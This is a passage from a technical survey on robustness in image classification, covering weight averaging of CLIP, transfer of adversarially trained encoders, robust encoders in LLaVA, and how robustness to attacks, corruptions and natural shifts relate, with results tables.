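A poor starting head can't fully explain lost robustness. CLIP's text encoder supplies a working head before any fine-tuning. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started from that head, but fine-tuning on ImageNet still lowered CLIP's average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.4% to 68.6%.

Their remedy is to average each weight of the original model, θ₀, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one, θ₁:

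θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.5, the averaged model did better than both of the others on ImageNet and on every shifted test set.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% |
| Average of the two | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% |

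It is surprising that averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models works at all, because averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually produces a network no better than guessing. Fine-tuning apparently keeps the weights close enough to the original that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two models.

Weight averaging is easier to understand when fine-tuning changes only the head. Class scores are then linear in the weights that changed, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the models make different mistakes and that each tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. The original model therefore has more influence on the averaged scores for most shifted images, while the fine-tuned model has more influence for ordinary ImageNet photographs. Researchers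 still don't fully understand why averaging works when fine-tuning changes the whole network.

Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but differed by up to eight points on shifted data, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy could easily choose the worse one. Setting α to 0.5 requires no shifted data and gave an average accuracy of 76.9%, close to the 77.4% from the best possible α.

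The original model needs a head that already works, which most encoders lack. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* avoids this problem by averaging a linear-probed model with one that was fine-tuned after its head was trained. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late checkpoints of language models fine-tuned on mathematics problems. It aims to combine the early checkpoint's varied answers with the late one's higher first-attempt accuracy, rather than to improve robustness to shifted data.

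### Do adversarially trained encoders transfer better?

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained encoders often transfer better than standard ones, even though adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy and encoders with lower ImageNet accuracy usually transfer worse. They trained four kinds of ResNet on ImageNet with various ℓ₂ limits on the perturbations, then reused the encoders for 12 other image classification tasks.

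With frozen encoders, the best adversarially trained networks averaged 73.6% on the new tasks, compared with 68.5% for the best ordinary ones. The advantage was much smaller when full fine-tuning also updated the encoder, with averages of 87.3% and 86.6%.

More than half of the total gain with frozen encoders came from two datasets. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.1% to 81.2% on CIFAR-100, but by less than a quarter of a percentage point on flowers, pets and textures. Salman and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the level of detail in the images. CIFAR images are tiny and have to be enlarged for an ImageNet encoder, so an encoder that is insensitive to fine detail loses little. When they shrank the other datasets' images to the same size and enlarged them again, accuracy depended on the perturbation limit in much the same way as for CIFAR.

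The best limit was 3 for CIFAR-10 but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets, so a developer may have to try several encoders to get the benefit. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) independently found that adversarially trained networks learned new tasks faster and reached higher accuracy on them. Fine-tuning only the last few blocks of the network gave the best results.

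### Does resistance to attack survive?

Salman and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the new tasks, so their results don't show whether the new classifiers resist attacks. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, had tested this with new heads trained on unattacked images. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet, under a 20-step PGD attack with a max-norm limit of 5/255.

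| Encoder | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, frozen | 90.5% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 0.1% |
| Adversarially trained, frozen | 88.3% | 22.7% | 68.9% | 15.2% |

Some robustness survives even though the new heads were never trained on attacked images. But networks trained adversarially on the new task itself reached 53.1% and 29.5% accuracy under attack, so the inherited robustness is only about half as good. The encoder's robustness was also limited before transfer, with about 27% accuracy under attack on ImageNet.

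Retraining more of the network can destroy this robustness. Shafahi and colleagues divided a network into 17 blocks and retrained it on ordinary images, starting with the last block and adding earlier ones. Accuracy under attack held up when they retrained only the final blocks, then fell suddenly as they included more. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that the earliest layers of CLIP provide most of its robustness after adversarial fine-tuning.

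Sometimes, however, it's better to retrain more than the head. In *CARTL*'s (2021) experiments, a new head alone wasn't accurate enough on the new task, which also limited its accuracy under attack. Retraining the last few layers improved both. Shafahi and colleagues also had some success retraining the whole network with lifelong-learning methods, which discourage it from forgetting what it learned before.

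With very few images per class, a frozen robust encoder with a new head had better clean accuracy and robustness than a network fine-tuned on attacked images. With more data, the fine-tuned network was more robust but had lower clean accuracy, and fine-tuning took about three times as much computation.

### Copying from another model

Developers can also reuse a model as a teacher by training a second model, the student, to imitate part of what it does. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained small vision transformers to copy a teacher's attention maps, which determine how much each patch of an image draws on every other patch. The students learned their own features from scratch. Their attention maps ended up 97 times closer to the teacher's than those of a network fine-tuned from the teacher's weights, but the students kept a smaller share of their accuracy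 on shifted images than the fine-tuned network did.

Much of that gap came from stopping training when clean accuracy levelled off. When Ponnock let the students complete their planned training, the gap nearly closed in two of three runs, although the attention maps hardly changed. Robustness seems to depend more on the features than on the attention maps, at least in small networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. A method can also look less robust in a comparison just because its training ended too early.

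Copying can also transfer resistance to attacks. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, noticed that an ordinary CLIP model keeps most of its accuracy on images perturbed to fool a CLIP model with a different architecture. The second model can therefore learn from the first model's answers on these images, without needing a robust teacher that takes a lot of compute to train. The first model isn't robust in the usual sense, since an attacker could easily build perturbations against it directly.

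Plain copying lowered clean accuracy a lot, from 75% to 61% for one student on photographs of food. Fu and colleagues reduced this loss by first training the student at a low learning rate, then repeatedly averaging its weights with those from that first stage. They report that this improved both clean accuracy and robustness.

### Robust encoders inside larger models

Making an image encoder robust could also protect the larger vision-language models that use it, but the encoder has to remain accurate on a wide range of images. Nie and colleagues report that ordinary CLIP averages 69.8% accuracy on 16 clean datasets, while FARE, a version fine-tuned on adversarially perturbed ImageNet images, averages 56.2%.

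Changes to the later layers seem to cause some of this loss. When Nie and colleagues repeated their layer-replacement experiment on photographs of flowers, the later replacements lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Those layers had apparently adapted too closely to ImageNet.

R-Adapt leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. It blurs the image slightly and mixes fixed values into the output of the first attention layer, which makes that layer less sensitive to the image. In the main version, these values are learned from 2,000 attacked images. Accuracy on clean images averages 67.0%, so most of the loss in clean accuracy disappears.

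The robustness figures are less convincing. Nie and colleagues report 57.2% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the same as under one of its components alone, and ordinary PGD lowered accuracy further, to 53.5%. Under another attack, accuracy was 59.4% at limits of both 2/255 and 4/255. A stronger attack or a larger limit should normally lower accuracy more, so the true worst-case accuracy is probably lower than any of these figures.

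R-Adapt was then used in LLaVA, which passes CLIP's representation of an image to a language model. The attack was designed to make LLaVA mistake one object for another, with a large perturbation limit of 16/255. The test used 300 photographs with three questions each.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.0% | 22.6% | 21.3% |
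| R-Adapt, trained at 4/255 | 100.0% | 36.3% | 38.7% |
| R-Adapt, trained at 16/255 | 98.3% | 79.4% | 85.3% |

Robustness can therefore carry over from the encoder to a larger model, but here it depended heavily on training against attacks of the same size. The scores measure only whether LLaVA still identifies the original object, not how well it would answer harder questions about an attacked image. Wang and colleagues also found that robust encoders can share weaknesses, so a perturbation built against a question-answering system that uses one robust encoder may also work against a system that uses another.

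## Does robustness to one kind of change bring robustness to the others?

Robustness to one kind of change sometimes brings robustness to others, but no remedy tested so far helps with every kind, and a remedy for one can reduce robustness to another. Most of the evidence concerns adversarial training, which also lowers accuracy on clean inputs, so a comparison is hard to interpret unless the researchers accounted for that drop.

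### Adversarial training and corruptions

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested four versions of the same network on CIFAR-10-C. One had ordinary training, one was trained on images with Gaussian noise, one had adversarial training, and one was trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of ordinary image operations. They removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations because the test includes both changes. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels of corruption severity.

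| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

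Adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and some kinds of blur but reduced it under fog and changes in contrast. Yin and colleagues didn't control for clean accuracy, which fell by nine points. The loss on contrast is smaller than that, so the network's lower overall accuracy could explain all of it. The 17-point loss on fog is much harder to explain this way.

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the measure. It raised average accuracy by almost four points, but the mean corruption error got worse, rising from 100 to 108. Mean corruption error divides by the ordinary network's errors, so it gives a lot of weight to corruptions that network already handled well. Under changed brightness, for example, the error rose from 5% to 13%.

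Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. One can write any image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves make up edges and fine texture. For a corruption C, the share of its effect that lies in the high frequencies is

‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

where H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. The share is relatively large for noise and for many kinds of blur, and small for fog and contrast. If adversarial training and Gaussian noise both teach a network to ignore high frequencies, the network should cope better with noise and blur. It would then depend more on the low frequencies, which fog and contrast alter.

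To test this, the researchers added single waves of a fixed size to the images. The ordinary network made many errors on all but the lowest-frequency waves. The other two networks were far more robust to high-frequency waves and somewhat less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. The researchers also trained a network without noise or attacks, behind a filter that removes high frequencies. The filter raised accuracy from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and lowered it from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the filter alone reproduces the pattern.

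The explanation works less well for low frequencies. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though the training should have prepared it for fog. They suggest that natural images contain so much low-frequency information that a network can't learn to ignore it. Other explanations of this type have also had mixed success. Yang and colleagues cite a large 2024 evaluation in which several assumptions about how a network's biases affect its robustness did not hold.

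Attacks on the adversarially trained network produced mostly low-frequency perturbations, so frequency doesn't explain adversarial vulnerability either. Removing high frequencies from an image, as JPEG compression does, therefore can't be expected to stop an attacker.

In Mouton and colleagues' tests on medical images, adversarial training raised balanced accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on corrupted tissue slides and from 27.7% to 60.9% on corrupted retinal scans. It did better than ordinary training on four of the five datasets, all except chest X-rays. The adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy, so better clean accuracy can't explain these gains. The networks were fairly small and had no pretraining.

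### Synthetic and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its clean accuracy predicts. They compared models' effective robustness on altered images with that on ImageNetV2, a set of new, unaltered photographs. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore explained only about 6% of the variation in robustness to the new photographs.

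Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than average robustness across corruptions did. But models trained on those corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on new datasets.

Neighbouring video frames are an exception, perhaps because they differ only slightly, as an attacked image does from its original. In the video test mentioned earlier, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarial training added 6.7 points of effective robustness on average but lowered the ResNet-50s' accuracy by 8.5 points. On a second video collection, it added 4.9 points of effective robustness and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Adversarial training made predictions steadier in both cases, but the ordinary ResNet-50 was still correct more often.

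Hendrycks and colleagues replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) that training on synthetically altered images can help with natural shifts. They tested ResNet-50s on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R and on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. One of their methods, DeepAugment, creates distorted training images by passing images through an image-processing network whose internal computations are randomly altered.

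| Training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretraining on about ten times more labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |

DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error on renditions by almost 11 points while the error on photographs practically didn't change, so better clean accuracy can't explain the gain. Synthetic augmentations also helped on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, but they didn't help with a change of country. Classifiers trained on shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada had roughly double the error rate on shopfronts in France, whichever augmentation was used in training.

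The two groups partly agree. Taori and colleagues also measured DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R and found 11.2 points of effective robustness. Augmentations that alter texture seem to help when the shift is in texture or sharpness. There is little evidence that they help when the shift is to new kinds of building or to another sample of ordinary photographs.

The evidence on whether adversarial training helps with renditions is mixed. In the table, adversarial training raises the error on renditions, but it also raises the error on photographs by 17 points. The adversarially trained network keeps 42% of its clean accuracy on renditions, compared with 39% for the ordinary one. Taori and colleagues found that another adversarially trained network, with layers that remove noise from its features, was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than its ordinary counterpart.

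### Adversarial training and spurious features

One might expect adversarial training to make a network rely less on misleading cues, since it discourages the use of fragile patterns. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that it can do the opposite. They start with a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the answer, and spurious ones, which merely accompany the core features in training. For Gaussian inputs, they prove that the average squared error under attack is

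(1 − 2/π) σ² + (√(2/π) · σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack, ε is the attacker's limit and θ is the list of weights. The norm ‖θ‖ depends on the attack. For an ℓ₂ limit it is √(Σθᵢ²), and for a max-norm limit it is Σ|θᵢ|. Adversarial training therefore rewards small weights as well as accuracy.

Suppose a model has one core feature and one spurious feature that always equals it in training. Weights of 1 and 0 predict perfectly, and so do weights of ½ and ½. Under an ℓ₂ attack, the penalty ‖θ‖ is 1 for the first pair and 0.71 for the second, so training favours using the spurious feature. Under a max-norm attack, the penalty is 1 for both pairs, so using the spurious feature doesn't reduce it. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, weights of ½ and ⅙ are enough, and the max-norm penalty falls to 0.67. Training therefore favours using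 a spurious feature under either attack when its values are large compared with the perturbation.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained with ℓ₂ limits on the perturbations and half with max-norm limits. On ImageNet-C, whose corruptions leave objects in their usual surroundings, these networks kept about the same share of their clean accuracy as ordinary networks did. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places, they kept a smaller share than ordinary networks.

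Dividing by clean accuracy controls for it only roughly. In the earlier example of a trend line, an ordinary model with 90% clean accuracy reaches 82% on shifted data, and one with 80% reaches 68%. The ratio falls from 0.91 to 0.85, although neither model is unusually robust or fragile. Part of the loss on ObjectNet could arise this way. ObjectNet also changes the camera angle and the rotation of objects, which are unrelated to spurious backgrounds.

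Their tests with pasted backgrounds are more direct. In ImageNet-9, each object appears on a background from its own class or on a random one, and the difference in accuracy measures how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten ℓ₂ networks had a larger difference than ordinary networks, as did five of the ten max-norm networks. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ₂ limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary one. When they trained new heads on the frozen encoders for Waterbirds, the pasted-bird dataset, the accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger than for ordinary networks in all ten ℓ₂ networks and six of the ten max-norm ones.

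A spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the tint partly predicted the class. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the link also held in the test images.

### When perturbations increase reliance on a spurious feature

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show that the outcome depends on which feature is easier to use. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

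- The core feature z₁ is Gaussian with mean yμ₁.
- The spurious feature z₂ is Gaussian with mean yμ₂ in a share ζ of cases, and with mean −yμ₂ in the rest.

The correlation strength ζ is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. At 0.5 it is useless, and in Waterbirds it is 0.95. The separability of feature n is

mₙ = μₙᵀ Σₙ⁻¹ μₙ

where Σₙ is the feature's covariance. It is large when the two clusters lie far apart compared with their spread. For a single number with variance 1, it is simply μ².

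Suppose μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2 and ζ = 0.95, so that the spurious feature is more separable than the core feature. A classifier that used only the core feature would be right 84% of the time, however often the spurious feature agreed with the label. The best linear classifier for the training data uses both features and is right 95% of the time in training, but only 63% of the time on a balanced test, where the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time. If the means are swapped, the best classifier gets 96% on the balanced test because it relies less on the spurious feature.

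Full adversarial training is hard to analyse, so Wang and colleagues simplify it to two stages:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the clean training data.
2. Perturb each training example in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin.
3. Fit a second classifier to the perturbed data, and compare the two on a balanced test.

A max-norm perturbation moves both features by the same amount, so it removes a larger share of the signal from the weaker one. With ε = 0.1 in the example, the core feature's mean falls by 10%, and the spurious feature's mean falls by 5% when that feature agrees with the label. The second classifier relies more on the spurious feature, and balanced accuracy falls from 63% to 58%. If the means are swapped, the second classifier relies less on the spurious feature, and balanced accuracy rises very slightly.

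An ℓ₂ perturbation moves each feature in proportion to the weight the first classifier gave it. If that classifier relied mainly on the core feature, the perturbation mainly changes that feature, which pushes the second classifier towards relying on the spurious feature.

Wang and colleagues' results over a range of settings are:

- When the spurious feature is more separable and ζ is high, both kinds of perturbation increase reliance on it.
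- When the core feature is more separable, max-norm perturbations can reduce that reliance even if ζ is high.
- When ζ is moderate, small max-norm perturbations reduce it over a wide range of separabilities.
- With ℓ₂ perturbations, they found no consistent region where reliance falls.

The moderate case makes sense because the spurious feature's average signal is weak. With ζ = 0.6 and μ₂ = 2, the average of z₂ for a positive example is 0.4, and a perturbation of 0.1 removes a quarter of it.

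This may explain why Moayeri and colleagues' results were consistent for ℓ₂ networks and mixed for max-norm ones. Wang and colleagues got similar results with standard adversarial training, but all their experiments used artificial data and linear classifiers. The separability of a background in real photographs is still hard to measure, so a developer can't use the theory to predict what will happen to a particular network.

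### Does resistance to attack survive a shift?

Most tests of adversarial robustness use attacks on images from the training distribution. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models trained to resist attacks, mostly by adversarial training, under 23 dataset shifts and six threat shifts. In a dataset shift, the attack stays the same but the images come from another source or have one of the 15 common corruptions. In a threat shift, the images still come from the training distribution but the attack is unfamiliar: it may allow larger perturbations, use a different norm, or change colour or shape without a norm bound.

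One leading CIFAR-10 model was right on 70.7% of attacked images from the usual test set. This fell to 44.4% under dataset shifts and 35.8% under threat shifts. On most dataset shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted images rose in nearly a straight line with robust accuracy on the usual ones. Li and colleagues extended each line to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on the usual images:

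ceiling = slope × 100 + intercept

| | CIFAR-10, max-norm | CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | ImageNet, max-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop under dataset shifts | 18 points | 20 points | 27 points |
| Average drop under threat shifts | 18 points | 42 points | 22 points |
| Ceiling under dataset shifts | 66% | 71% | 43% |
| Ceiling under threat shifts | 52% | 35% | 52% |

If the trends continue, better scores on the usual robustness test will never make these models reliable under distribution shift. On ImageNet, a gain of ten points on that test comes with a gain of about one point in robustness under fog.

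The ceilings are rough because they extend a trend from models that reach about 70% at best to a hypothetical one that reaches 100%. The trend lines also fit poorly for noise, fog and contrast, and for some kinds of attack. Resistance to attacks bounded by one norm predicted resistance to attacks bounded by another fairly well, but hardly predicted resistance to an attack that bends the image slightly. Models trained with some methods also depart from the trend. One model ranked 70th on the usual test but third under shift, because it kept 46.2% accuracy against unfamiliar attacks.

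Robustness to corruptions brought almost no resistance to adversarial attack. CARD-Deck, the leading method on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard, had 96.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images and 83.5% on shifted ones. Under attack, its accuracy on the clean images fell to 1.0%, compared with 49.4% for a small adversarially trained network.

### Large pretrained encoders

The broadest recent comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), tested 326 ImageNet classifiers, including vision-language models, and divided each robustness score by clean accuracy. It found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to corruptions or to unfamiliar styles. But in a selection of models similar to an earlier study's, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.69, so whether two kinds of robustness appear correlated can depend on which models are tested.

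Comparing matched models shows the effect of adversarial training more clearly. Hesse and colleagues found that it improved robustness to unfamiliar styles relative to clean accuracy, as well as resistance to attack. Their style tests included sketches, silhouettes and images with altered texture, so the result doesn't conflict with the losses on unusual backgrounds. Training on a larger dataset improved most of their measures but lowered the adversarial robustness of transformers.

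CLIP is robust to some kinds of change but not others. It handles sketches and paintings far better than ImageNet-trained networks do, but Adachi and colleagues found it weak on corrupted images. *R-TPT* (2025) reports that CLIP copes with natural shifts, but that a version with a ResNet-50 encoder had 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet under adversarial attack.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning also makes CLIP's representations change much less when random noise is added to the pixels, though this doesn't show that accuracy on noisy images improves. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), adversarially fine-tuned encoders also agreed better with people about which images look alike. None of these tests measured whether fine-tuning makes CLIP rely more on backgrounds, so it is unclear whether Moayeri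 and colleagues' trade-off applies to CLIP.

Results on text are just as mixed. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, cites some methods for one kind of shift that also helped with other kinds, and some that made performance worse. For example, removing training examples that a simple classifier can solve from superficial cues lowered accuracy on ordinary text and sometimes on shifted text too.

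The table rates the evidence for each pair in image classification.

| Robustness to | Effect on robustness to | Clean accuracy controlled? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Noise and some blur: gain | Not on CIFAR-10; gains on medical images came despite lower clean accuracy | Fairly strong |
| Attacks | Fog and contrast: loss | No | Moderate for fog, weak for contrast |
| Corruptions | Attacks: almost none | Yes, in effect, since clean accuracy was high | Strong for the two methods tested |
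| Corruptions | New ordinary photographs: little | Yes | Strong for models up to 2020 |
| Varied augmentations | Renditions: gain | Yes | Fairly strong |
| Varied augmentations | Another country: little or none | Not reported | Weak, from one dataset |
| Attacks | Neighbouring video frames: steadier, but often less accurate | Yes | Moderate |
| Attacks | Unusual backgrounds: loss, mainly with ℓ₂ limits | Partly | Moderate |
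| Attacks on familiar images | The same attacks on shifted images: partial | Not applicable; compares robust accuracy | Strong for the trend, weak for the exact ceilings |
| Unfamiliar styles, in CLIP | Corruptions and attacks: little or none | No | Strong for attacks, moderate for corruptions |
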